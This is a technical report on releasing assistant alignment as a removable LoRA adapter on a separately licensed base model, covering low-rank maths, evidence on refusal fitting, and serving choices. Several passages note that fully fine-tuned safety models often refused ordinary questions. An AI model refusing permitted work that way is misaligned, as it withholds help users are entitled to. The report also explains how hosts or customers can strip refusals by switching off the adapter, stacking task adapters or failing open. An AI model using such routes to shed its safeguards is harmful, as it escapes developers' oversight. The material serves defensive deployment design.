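# Shipping AI alignment as a removable adapter on separately licensed base weights

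## What it means to ship assistant behaviour as an adapter

Developers build a language-model assistant in two stages. They first train a model to predict text, which takes most of the computing power, and then train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. They usually release the result as one large set of numbers. They can also store the changes from the second stage in a small separate file, called an alignment adapter, which software applies to the first-stage model at run time. Because the adapter and the model are separate files, different firms can train, license and distribute them, and anyone who has both can run the model without the adapter.

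### Weights, base models and post-training

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what it does. In a neural network they set the strength of the connections between simple processing units, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. A 70-billion-parameter model has 70 billion of these numbers, nearly all arranged in large rectangular tables, or matrices. If anyone may download the weights, under whatever licence, the model is open-weight. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, puts published weights at the centre of the debate on openness in AI, because people who have the weights can reuse, modify and adapt the model.

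The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, since a list of questions is also plausible text. Post-training turns this model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. The model also learns to refuse at this stage, because the examples include harmful requests paired with refusals for it to imitate.

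Post-training takes much less time than base training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of post-training, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. These are elapsed days, and some of the base training used only half the cluster, so the ratio is rough. An organisation that could never afford base training may well be able to afford post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

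The stages overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and written-out reasoning into the later part of base training to prepare the model for the training that followed. A base model running without an adapter may therefore still behave a little like an assistant.

### The LoRA formula

The usual format for a small file of weight changes is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a method from Microsoft that Hu, Shen and colleagues described in *LoRA* (2021). They left the original weights untouched and trained only a compact correction to each matrix they wanted to change. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments on the method by an AI company, writes the correction like this:

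$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W$ is one weight matrix of the base model, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and $W'$ is the matrix the model uses while the adapter is on. $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. Their product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so software can add the two. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 32$, the value that Thinking Machines Lab used, and a rank of 16, the software doubles $BA$ before adding it. Dividing by $r$ lets a developer try several ranks without searching for a new learning rate for each. Every adapted matrix has its own $A$ and $B$.

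The rank limits what the adapter can change. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so every row of the correction is a multiple of $A$. At rank 16, the correction is a sum of sixteen such rank-1 matrices. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting a model to a new task requires only a low rank, and in their experiments with GPT-3 a rank of one or two was enough, although the matrices allowed a rank of up to 12,288. They were adapting the model to single tasks, such as turning questions into database queries, which require storing less than a whole assistant's behaviour does.

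A low-rank adapter can be much smaller than the matrix it modifies. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the width of the 8-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), holds 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers for each of $B$ and $A$, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.78% of the original. Doubling the rank doubles that share. At the same rank, an adapter for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix is 0.39% of the original's size.

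Published adapter sizes for whole models vary widely with the rank and the number of matrices the developer adapts. Hu and colleagues cut the file for an adapted GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB, or 0.01% of the original size, but they used rank 4 and changed only two kinds of matrix. Thinking Machines Lab got better results from adapting every layer, and at rank 256 its adapter for Llama 3.1 8B had 0.70 billion parameters, almost 9% of the model.

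### What switching the adapter off leaves behind

When the model runs, each input $x$ passes through both parts of the formula:

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

The software computes $Wx$ from the base model, computes the adapter's correction separately, and adds the two. Switching the adapter off skips the correction and leaves exactly $Wx$, because neither training nor loading the adapter changes $W$. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide explains that $B$ starts as all zeros, so before training the correction is zero and the model behaves exactly as the base does.

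Adapter software normally lets users turn an adapter off. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* page, the manual for the most widely used adapter library, lists a single command for returning to the base model, alongside the commands for adding and swapping adapters. Training programs also use this feature. One common form of preference training compares the model being trained with the model it started from. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* function provides the starting model by temporarily turning the adapter off, so the program doesn't need to keep a second copy in memory.

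A host can also compute $W'$ once, store it and discard the two thin matrices. This produces a merged checkpoint, a single set of weights that includes the adapter and has no switch to turn it off. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting $BA$ recovers $W$, but this requires a copy of the adapter. If the base is an open-weight model, nobody needs to do the subtraction, because $W$ is still available from its original source.

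### Adapters, weight differences, system prompts and filters

An adapter is one of several ways to add behaviour to a base model. These methods differ in where the behaviour is stored and who can remove it.

A full-rank weight difference is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, with no limit on rank. It can represent any change that training makes to the weights, but it has as many parameters as the base model. Several research groups that built on Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 released their work in this form, under the name "delta". A system prompt is a set of instructions that the host places before the user's first message. It changes no weights, and the model processes it as text each time. An external content filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that screens requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user.

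| Mechanism | Where the behaviour sits | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, kept separate | In the weights, as a small file beside the base | Whoever runs the files, with one command |
| Full-rank weight difference | In the weights, as a file as large as the base | Whoever holds the base, by running it alone |
| System prompt | In the text of the conversation | Whoever runs the model, by editing the text |
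| External content filter | In a program around the model | Whoever runs the model, by leaving the program out |

People who use the model through someone else's service cannot switch off any of the four, and can only try to get round them with cleverly worded requests. This changes once people have the weights on their own machines. Two policy documents, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both call it trivial to disable an external safeguard on an open-weight model. This claim concerns filters and similar add-ons, and the usual response is to train the safeguard into the weights, where removing it takes at least some work. An alignment adapter complicates that response because its behaviour is in the weights and it changes how the model computes every answer, yet a host can leave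 it out as easily as a filter.

Leaving out the adapter also has larger consequences than leaving out a filter. A post-trained model without the filter still has its own refusals. Removing an adapter that carries all of the post-training removes those refusals along with most of the model's skill at following instructions, which gives an honest host a commercial reason to keep the adapter on. The host has no such reason if the adapter carries only the refusals.

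### Four parties and a running example

The arrangement has four parties. The base supplier trains and licenses the base model. The adapter publisher trains and releases the adapter. The host runs the two together as a service or distributes the files. The user sends requests and reads the answers.

Suppose firm A licenses a 70-billion-parameter base model, firm B publishes an alignment adapter for it, and firm C hosts the pair for paying customers. If A's model has the shape of Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and B adapts all the attention and feed-forward matrices at rank 16, the adapter has about 207 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up 0.4 GB and the base 140 GB. B's release contains none of A's weights. In Hugging Face's format, it consists of the adapter's matrices and a short configuration file that names the base model to load.

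A, B and C have very uneven control over the result. A chooses the base's training data and licence terms, and may never see what B does with the base. B decides how the assistant behaves in B's own tests, but once the adapter is released, B cannot control which copy of the base a host loads it onto, or whether the host loads it at all. C decides everything at run time, including the system prompt, the filter and any further adapters. C's customers see only the answers and cannot directly check which adapter produced them.

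Security researchers already treat the adapter publisher as a separate party. The threat model in *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) includes a "careless or malicious" publisher who controls neither the base model nor the software that serves it. The publisher trains an adapter on a specialist subject with no safety examples, and the combined model stops refusing harmful requests. This is a task adapter, which teaches a particular job, subject or style, and it damages refusals that were in the underlying model. In the running example, the refusals are in B's file. C may well want both kinds of adapter at once, such as B's alignment adapter and a task adapter for medical records.

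One firm can fill several of these roles. A might publish its own alignment adapter, or B might run the service. If C distributes the files instead of running a service, each customer who loads them becomes a host and can turn the adapter on or off.

### How much of this is current practice

Most assistants today ship as one complete set of weights with the post-training already in it. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model, compared six open-weight base models from four developers with their assistant versions, and in each case the developer had released the assistant as a full checkpoint. Olmo 3 also has separate full downloads for the base, reasoning and conversational models. Some developers don't release the base. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, so outsiders have nothing to attach an alignment adapter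 to. Apple uses adapters for individual features, but according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), it updated all of the model's parameters in the reinforcement-learning part of post-training.

Task adapters, by contrast, are common. The Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for sharing models, holds hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). The model with the most adapters at the time was Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, so those adapters sit on top of Meta's alignment and do not supply it. The tooling is also mature. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) lists two widely used serving programs that support LoRA and a commercial service for training adapters. Thinking Machines Lab describes how one server can keep many adapters in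 memory with a single base model and process requests for all of them together.

Putting the alignment itself into such a file is still mostly a research proposal. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats safety as another domain that can have its own adapter, trains LoRA adapters on safety data alone, and compares them with retraining the full model. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) departs further from standard LoRA by using safety modules that take the base model's internal signals as input and produce a separate output, which the host blends with the base model's output at an adjustable strength. It started from Zephyr-7B, which already followed instructions but had no explicit safety training. Both designs therefore concern refusals. Firm B in the running example is supplying the whole assistant,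 so results for a safety-only adapter apply only partly to its case.

### The decisions, in order

B first has to find out whether the behaviour fits in a low-rank adapter. If it fits poorly, B would have to ship a full-rank weight difference or a complete model instead. B and C then choose between a separate adapter, a merged checkpoint and an adapter that C can switch on and off while the service runs. Before release, B needs to measure how easily someone could remove the alignment, and test what happens when a host swaps the adapter for another, stacks a task adapter on it or merges the two. The results affect how firmly the adapter should be tied to A's base and how safe the base should be when run alone.

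The next decisions are how to inspect, update and withdraw a file that other people already have. A and B must agree on compatible licence terms, and all three firms need to know which of them is responsible for harm caused by the base and adapter together. A and B also each need a plan for a leak. If A's base leaks, strangers have a capable model without B's refusals, while B's adapter alone is of little use to anyone who lacks the base.

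## Deciding whether the behaviour fits in a low-rank adapter

Firm B can settle this question by training an adapter and a full fine-tune on the same data and comparing the two models. Several groups have published such comparisons. Adapters of very low rank often match full fine-tuning, even though the weight differences between finished assistant models and their base models have almost the highest rank possible. Both findings are sound, and understanding why they are compatible helps B predict which parts of an assistant will fit in an adapter.

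### Adapters trained alongside full fine-tuning

The broadest comparison comes from Thinking Machines Lab, which trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Its supervised experiments trained models to imitate example answers from two public datasets, Tulu3 for instruction following and OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. For every rank, the lab searched for the best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate would put at least one at a disadvantage.

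High-rank adapters followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed it at first, then improved more slowly, as if they had run out of capacity.

Thinking Machines Lab judged these runs by log loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the reference answers. Log loss is a sensitive test of whether a model has absorbed its training data, but a poor test of refusals because it averages over every word in the dataset. Two models with nearly equal loss could still respond differently to a rare dangerous request.

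The results were stronger for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers. On two sets of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the same peak score with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning. Qwen3 8B, on a larger and harder set, also trained almost identically at every rank.

An argument about information had led Thinking Machines Lab to expect this. Each attempt at a problem ends in a single reward, right or wrong, so it can teach the model about one bit. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each:

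$$10{,}000 \times 32 \times 1 \text{ bit} = 320{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, more than nine for every bit. This argument does not depend on the subject being mathematics. If B scores each answer once for honesty or tone and trains on that score, each answer supplies only a few bits, and a small adapter should have room for them. The experiments covered only mathematics, so this is a prediction.

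Supervised training supplies far more information because the model learns from every word of every example. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical datasets carry around one bit per token (a word or part of a word), and cites earlier research in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. B's rank-16 adapter has about 207 million parameters, so if B cautiously allows one parameter per bit, the adapter has room for about 200 million tokens of example answers. B probably needs less capacity than this estimate implies, since a model can learn a pattern without memorising every example of it. Thinking Machines Lab calls the required capacity an open question, so B should use the estimate only to choose a first rank to try.

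LoRA's performance also fell more than full fine-tuning's when batches were large, meaning many examples per training step. Capacity was not the problem, because raising the rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, so B can largely avoid this by using them.

The other situation was a poor choice of matrices to adapt. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold most of the parameters. Adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse. At rank 256, with 0.25 billion parameters, they did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward layers, which had 0.24 billion. Many published recipes follow Hu and colleagues in adapting only attention, so a poor result from one of them is weak evidence against LoRA in general.

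### Finished weight differences have nearly full rank

In *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) subtracted the base model's weights from the assistant's for two small assistants, Google's gemma-2b-it and Mistral AI's mistral-7b-it. Most of the differences had full rank, although low-rank differences might be expected if assistant behaviour needs only a low-rank change. The differences in the feed-forward matrices had full rank in every layer of both models (2,048 for Gemma and 4,096 for Mistral), as did those in two of the four kinds of attention matrix. The other two kinds fell slightly short of full rank in most layers, with larger gaps in Mistral's first two layers. Only the difference in Gemma's token embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers, had strikingly low rank, at 97 out of a possible 2,048.

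Rank is a blunt measure, because it counts every direction in which the matrix changed at all, however faintly. Rounding the weights to 16 bits can create many faint directions by itself. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, ran a more practical test, measuring how large a low-rank file must be to rebuild the difference closely. The method starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, largest first:

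$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the weight difference, each $\sigma_i$ is the size of a piece, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its column and row. Keeping the first $r$ pieces gives $\Delta W_r$, the best possible rank-$r$ copy. Wang increased $r$ until the remaining error was at most 5% of the size of the whole difference:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W - \Delta W_r \rVert_F}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F} \le 0.05$$

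The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Wang measured 88 blocks, or layers, across three sizes of Qwen2.5. In all but one, the two thin matrices took up more space than the original block, averaging about 1.2 times as much. For a square matrix, that ratio corresponds to a rank of about 60% of the width, or roughly 2,450 for a width of 4,096. B therefore can't subtract the base from an existing assistant and expect an ordinary-sized LoRA file to restore the same weights.

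### Reproducing behaviour is easier than reproducing weights

Wang's threshold is strict, because a 5% error measured this way leaves out only 0.25% of the sum of squares, and every entry of the matrix counts equally. A model's answers depend only on what the difference does to the signals that reach that matrix when the model runs. A direction that real text rarely activates, or that later layers don't use, takes as much storage as any other but hardly affects the output. Wang offers a similar explanation for why low-rank methods perform well even though they cannot reproduce the weights.

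The clearest direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took models trained with all their weights free to change and calculated how far each weight matrix had moved from its starting values. They kept only the largest rank-1 component of each matrix's change, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it back to the starting model. On average, the rebuilt models reached about 99% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. This figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it includes whatever the starting model could already do. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) similarly finds that reinforcement learning changes many components that add to the size of the overall change but contribute little to reasoning.

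When Cai and colleagues applied the same procedure to models trained with supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, accuracy depended heavily on how many pieces they kept. The differences from supervised fine-tuning were also 10 to 100 times larger than those from reinforcement learning. Most assistants go through both kinds of training, so the supervised stage probably accounts for much of the nearly full rank that Rios and colleagues measured. B should worry most about rank for that stage.

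*Structure Over Scale*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that raising the rank past a threshold during reinforcement learning can make training collapse beyond recovery at moderate batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab describes no such collapse. In its reinforcement-learning runs, LoRA reached a good final reward over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did. If B uses reinforcement learning, it has a reason to start with a low rank and raise it only if the adapter underperforms.

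### Training an adapter or compressing a full fine-tune

B could also train all the weights first and then compress their difference from the base weights. Ping, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-CoMe*, compared this with training an adapter directly, on the same 395,000 mathematics examples and 186,000 coding examples. They trained a rank-128 LoRA adapter on each set. They also fine-tuned the full model and compressed its weight difference, once by keeping only the largest low-rank pieces and once with their own method, Delta-CoMe.

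| Model | GSM8K (maths) | MATH (maths) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.0 | 2.9 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
| Full fine-tune, uncompressed | 65.4 | 18.6 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
| LoRA adapter, rank 128 | 58.3 | 11.4 | 17.6 | 31.8 |
| Full fine-tune, low-rank compression | 54.8 | 5.5 | 26.2 | 42.6 |
| Full fine-tune, Delta-CoMe | 65.1 | 18.0 | 39.6 | 44.9 |

The LoRA adapter did better than plain low-rank compression on mathematics but worse on code. Delta-CoMe beat both and came close to the uncompressed model. It stores the most important directions at high precision and many more at low precision, in a file one-sixteenth the size of the model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that leaves room for rank 128 at 16 bits per number or about rank 680 at 3 bits. In a preliminary test by Ping and colleagues on one maths model, the 16-bit version scored 43.3 and the 3-bit version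 51.8, so keeping more directions at lower precision worked better.

This comparison may understate how well LoRA can perform. Ping and colleagues report only one learning rate for their adapters and no search for a better one, and the Thinking Machines Lab results suggest that this choice matters a great deal. Even so, the gap on HumanEval is wide enough that rank 128 may not be sufficient for every skill B wants to add.

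Compression has also become harder as developers have trained on more data. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. The average change to a weight grew more than fourfold over that range, and existing compression methods lost more performance as the changes grew. On five heavily trained models, plain low-rank compression to one-eighth of the original size reduced performance by about 36% on average.

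That average doesn't show that compression preserved instruction following much better than coding. Compression cut the score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 82.2 to 75.4. The base model scored 34.6, so the compressed model kept about 86% of the improvement. On a coding benchmark, where the base scored 10.0, compression cut the score from 30.4 to 16.1, so the model kept only about 30% of the improvement. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct kept similar shares, 84% and 26%. Following instructions seems to need far fewer directions than the coding skill these models gained in the same training. An alignment adapter should therefore fit more easily when the base already has the skills and the adapter mainly has to bring them out.

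There is little evidence on how compression affects safety. Ping and colleagues tested low-rank compression on SafetyBench, where it preserved about three-quarters of Llama-2-chat 7B's improvement over its base model and almost all of the 13B version's. However, SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, and a model can pick the safe option from a list and still comply with a harmful request.

Compression gives B a middle option between a LoRA adapter and a full weight difference. For the 140 GB base in the running example, a Delta-CoMe file would be roughly 9 GB. A D-QRELO file at one-eighth size would be about 17.5 GB, and in tests by Li and colleagues this method lost about 6% of performance. But firm C would need serving software that can read the format, and Ping and colleagues had to write their own GPU code to run Delta-CoMe at a useful speed.

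### Refusals at rank 1 and rank 8

Of all the behaviours alignment covers, refusal has the best evidence that it fits in a low-rank adapter. In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) started with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and 14B, which solve hard problems but also answer many harmful requests. They trained the models on harmful requests paired with refusals, either through a rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward layers or by changing all the weights. They then tested safety on 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and reasoning on mathematics, science and coding problems.

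For the 7B model, the adapter's safety score was about 0.03 below full fine-tuning on a scale from 0 to 1, and its best versions scored higher than the original model on every reasoning test. For the 14B model, safety was comparable to full fine-tuning and reasoning dropped slightly. Full fine-tuning reduced reasoning scores much more. Some of that reduction probably came from over-refusal rather than lost ability, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned model often refused ordinary coding questions.

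Higher ranks did not improve on rank 1. With the 14B model, reasoning declined as the rank rose, and safety fell noticeably between rank 4 and rank 64 before recovering under full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimise. They used the same learning rate for all LoRA and full fine-tuning runs, which may explain some of these differences. The experiment shows that rank 1 can be enough, but it is weaker evidence that higher ranks are worse.

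*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* tested the same idea on three ordinary assistants, using 4,000 attempts to trick a model, each paired with a safe response. The adapters had rank 8 by default. The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and scores for general knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (MATH-500). Both fine-tuned versions learned from safety examples alone.

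| Assistant | Version | Attack success rate | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | As released | 40.1% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | With LoRA adapter | 7.8% | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| | Full fine-tune | 0.05% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | As released | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | With LoRA adapter | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| | Full fine-tune | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Mistral 7B | As released | 56.7% | 56.8 | 10.0 |
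| | With LoRA adapter | 7.2% | 53.4 | 12.6 |
| | Full fine-tune | 0.00% | 6.3 | 0.4 |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone produced models that often refused harmless questions, which probably explains much of the collapse in the MMLU scores of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. In practice a developer would mix in ordinary examples. When the researchers did that, the attack success rate after full fine-tuning was 16% for Qwen2.5 and 15% for Llama 3.1, both higher than with LoRA. They tried only a few mixtures, so a better one may exist, but the LoRA adapter needed no ordinary examples.

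The training method made a large difference. With preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, the LoRA adapter reduced Qwen2.5's attack success rate only from 40% to 29%. Full preference training on safety data alone reduced it to 16%. A low-rank adapter can evidently learn refusals by imitation, but B can't assume that other training methods will work as well through LoRA.

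These results cover only part of what B needs, because both papers added refusals to models that were already assistants. The safety tests used fixed collections of harmful requests, and the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, while the one in the running example has 70 billion. Neither paper tested whether the model is honest about what it doesn't know, behaves well over a long task with tools, or keeps a consistent character under pressure from a user. Refusal may also be unusually easy to fit. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier work in which a single direction in a model's internal signals controlled much of its refusal behaviour, and there is no comparable reason to expect honesty or judgement to be so simple.

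### The different marks that LoRA leaves in the weights

Two models with the same test score can still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular value decompositions of weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to directions already important in the base model. LoRA added strong new directions unlike any existing ones, called intruder dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B, these appeared at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none.

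Intruder dimensions caused some of the model's forgetting. When the researchers weakened them after training, the model became noticeably better at predicting ordinary text and lost very little of its new skill. Models trained with LoRA still forgot less overall than fully fine-tuned ones, though with some settings they forgot more. Intruder dimensions also built up when a model learned several tasks in sequence through LoRA, and these models tended to forget more of the earlier tasks.

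Shuttleworth and colleagues found that directions unlike any in the base model did interfere with its abilities, which complicates the explanation *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* gives for its results. That paper reports that its safety adapters work in directions nearly at right angles to the model's main ones, and concludes that they therefore don't interfere with the model's abilities. The angles are also weak evidence, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly at right angles. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to separate the directions further and got only small and inconsistent improvements. Measured scores are a better guide than the geometry, and the losses are small, between 1 and 3.5 points on MMLU for the three adapters in the table above.

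For B, the practical risk is forgetting when the same adapter is trained in several stages, as in post-training and later updates. After each stage, B should test the model on ordinary text and on skills that the stage didn't train, because a safety test alone wouldn't detect forgetting.

### What has been shown to fit, and at what rank

| Part of the assistant's behaviour | Evidence for a low-rank fit | Rank |
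|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests, added to an existing assistant | Good, at 7 to 14 billion parameters | 1 to 8 |
| Reasoning learned from rewards for correct answers | Good, at 8 billion parameters | 1 |
| Following instructions, learned from examples | Good by log loss, with few direct tests of behaviour | High enough for the dataset; tested up to 512 |
| New skill in mathematics or code, learned from large sets of examples | Mixed, with a wide gap on code at rank 128 | Possibly beyond ordinary ranks |
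| Refusals learned from preferences | Partial, and weaker than full fine-tuning | 8 |
| Honesty, conduct in long tasks, consistent character | Not tested in these comparisons | Unknown |

If B is adding only refusals to a model that is already an assistant, rank 8 is a reasonable start, and comparing it with rank 1 would take little compute. For the whole assistant, B should choose the rank based on the size of its supervised dataset, adapt every layer and search for the best learning rate at each rank it tries. File size is a poor reason to choose a lower rank, because even at rank 256, B's adapter would have about 3.3 billion parameters and take up 6.6 GB, less than 5% of the size of the base.

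B then needs a full fine-tune on the same data as a reference. This is expensive at 70 billion parameters, so B could first make the comparison on a smaller model from the same family, though the result may not carry over exactly. B should test both versions for refusal, over-refusal, honesty and performance on long tasks, since equal log loss doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. If the adapter matches the full fine-tune, B can ship it. If the adapter does worse only in mathematics or code, B can ask whether firm A could put those skills into the base, where they arguably belong. If it does worse in refusals or honesty even at rank 256, B should compress the full fine-tune and repeat the tests, and ship the full weight difference if the compressed version fails.

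## Choosing between a separate, merged or switchable adapter

Once firm B has a working adapter, firm C has to decide how to run it. C can keep it as a separate file and apply it while the model runs, merge it permanently into the base weights, or have a small extra network set the adapter's strength for each request. These options differ in memory use, speed and who can turn the alignment off. They also fail in different ways, which matters more than speed when the adapter is what makes the model refuse requests.

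### One base and many adapters on the same server

With separate files, C stores A's 140 GB base and B's 0.4 GB adapter, and the server combines them for each request. The same server can hold other adapters too. In the system that Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Punica*, describe, each request carries a prompt and the identifier of an adapter. For request $i$, the server computes

$$y_i = Wx_i + \frac{\alpha}{r_i}B_iA_ix_i$$

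The first term uses the same matrix $W$ for every request, so the GPU can process a whole batch of requests together. The second term depends on the adapter but takes little computation, and Chen and colleagues wrote GPU code that handles several adapters at once. In their measurements with short texts, increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 lengthened each step of text generation only from 11 to 13 milliseconds.

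In a test that closely resembles the running example, they ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on eight GPUs, with rank-16 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. This setup produced 441 to 446 tokens per second, however the requests were spread across adapters. The serving program vLLM produced 457 with the base model alone, so the adapters reduced throughput by about 3%. When requests needed different adapters, vLLM produced only 21 to 25 tokens per second, because at the time it couldn't batch those requests.

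Adding more adapters slows a server only slightly. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) kept adapters in the server's ordinary memory and copied them to the GPU as requests needed them. On one GPU with a 7-billion-parameter model, throughput fell from 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters to 7.61 with 2,000. Separately merged copies of the model ran out of memory at 100 adapters. Merging was faster when the server had a single adapter, but slower once it had to switch between more than two. These comparisons are from 2023, and current software has since adopted much of this work. SGLang, another serving program, uses methods from both Punica and S-LoRA, according to its manual, *LoRA Serving*.

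### When the base answers instead of the pair

On a server that keeps the adapter and base in separate files, the bare base is usually available too. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a client selects an adapter by naming it in the request's "model" field, and the server lists the base as another model that clients can name. In SGLang, a request that sets the adapter to "None" goes to the base, even when other requests in the batch use adapters. If C gives customers direct access to such a server, they can turn off B's alignment by changing one field.

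This behaviour is reasonable for task adapters. The example in vLLM's manual is an adapter that writes database queries, built on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Meta had already post-trained that model, so a request sent without the adapter still reaches an assistant that can refuse. In the running example, the same mistake sends the request to a model with no post-training.

A correctly named adapter can cause the same problem. vLLM currently allows one adapter per prompt, so a hospital's request that names C's medical-records adapter doesn't get B's alignment adapter. C would have to combine the two beforehand and test the combination separately.

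If the adapter's matrices have the wrong shape for the base, the software normally stops with an error, but other loading failures are harder to notice. tianpan.co's *The Adapter Compatibility Cliff* (2026), a blog post, describes cases in which the software discards mismatched weights without an error and the output looks exactly like the base model's. Hugging Face's Transformers library gave no warning when weights were missing from an adapter file until the change recorded in Hugging Face's *[PEFT] Add warning for missing key in LoRA adapter*. A warning in a log doesn't stop the server from answering. Red Hat reported a fault in its own adapters that reduced their accuracy. Older versions of vLLM had accepted these adapters without an error, but a newer version rejected them.

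C can also disable part of an adapter by accident. vLLM has a setting that improves speed by applying adapters only to chosen kinds of matrix. If C applied B's adapter only to the attention output matrices, most of B's changes would have no effect. The result might still be a fluent assistant, but with refusal behavior that B never tested.

When the adapter is missing, a server can either answer from the base model ("failing open") or return an error ("failing closed"). Failing open keeps the service running, but C may not notice the fault for some time, because the base model can still give plausible answers to ordinary questions. The first visible sign could be a harmful answer. Failing closed causes an outage, which C's monitoring will catch within minutes. If all the refusals come from B's adapter, C should set the server to fail closed.

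To get this behaviour, C can put a small program between its customers and the model server. The program fills in the name of B's adapter itself, rejects requests for anything else and never passes a request to the base. Before accepting traffic, it can send a fixed set of prompts to the pair and to the base. If the outputs are identical, the adapter isn't working, but different outputs don't prove that the whole adapter loaded, so C should also compare the pair's answers with reference answers from B. C needs to run this check on every machine. According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, both groups of machines need the adapter when a vLLM deployment reads prompts on some and generates answers on others.

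C should also disable run-time loading, which lets administrators add, replace or remove adapters without restarting the server. vLLM warns against using it in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. One loading option replaces an adapter but keeps its name, so a program that checks only names would not detect the change.

### What merging and rounding do to the adapter

A merged checkpoint already has $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ in its weights, so no request has to name an adapter and no adapter can fail to load. A reply in *Fine-tuning Qwen/Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct-FP8 with QLoRA on DGX Spark*, an NVIDIA forum thread, recommends merging for this reason to a user whose adapter triggered warnings in vLLM. The merged model is as large as the base and runs at the same speed. But each version needs its own full copy, so ten versions of a 70-billion-parameter assistant would take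 up 1,400 GB, compared with 144 GB for one base and ten separate adapters.

Merging also rounds the weights, because the sum has to fit the checkpoint's number format. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Model merging leads to different output*, a user merged a 32-bit adapter into a 16-bit model and found that only about 10% of the model's final internal values stayed identical and some changed significantly. The reply was that some loss of precision is inevitable.

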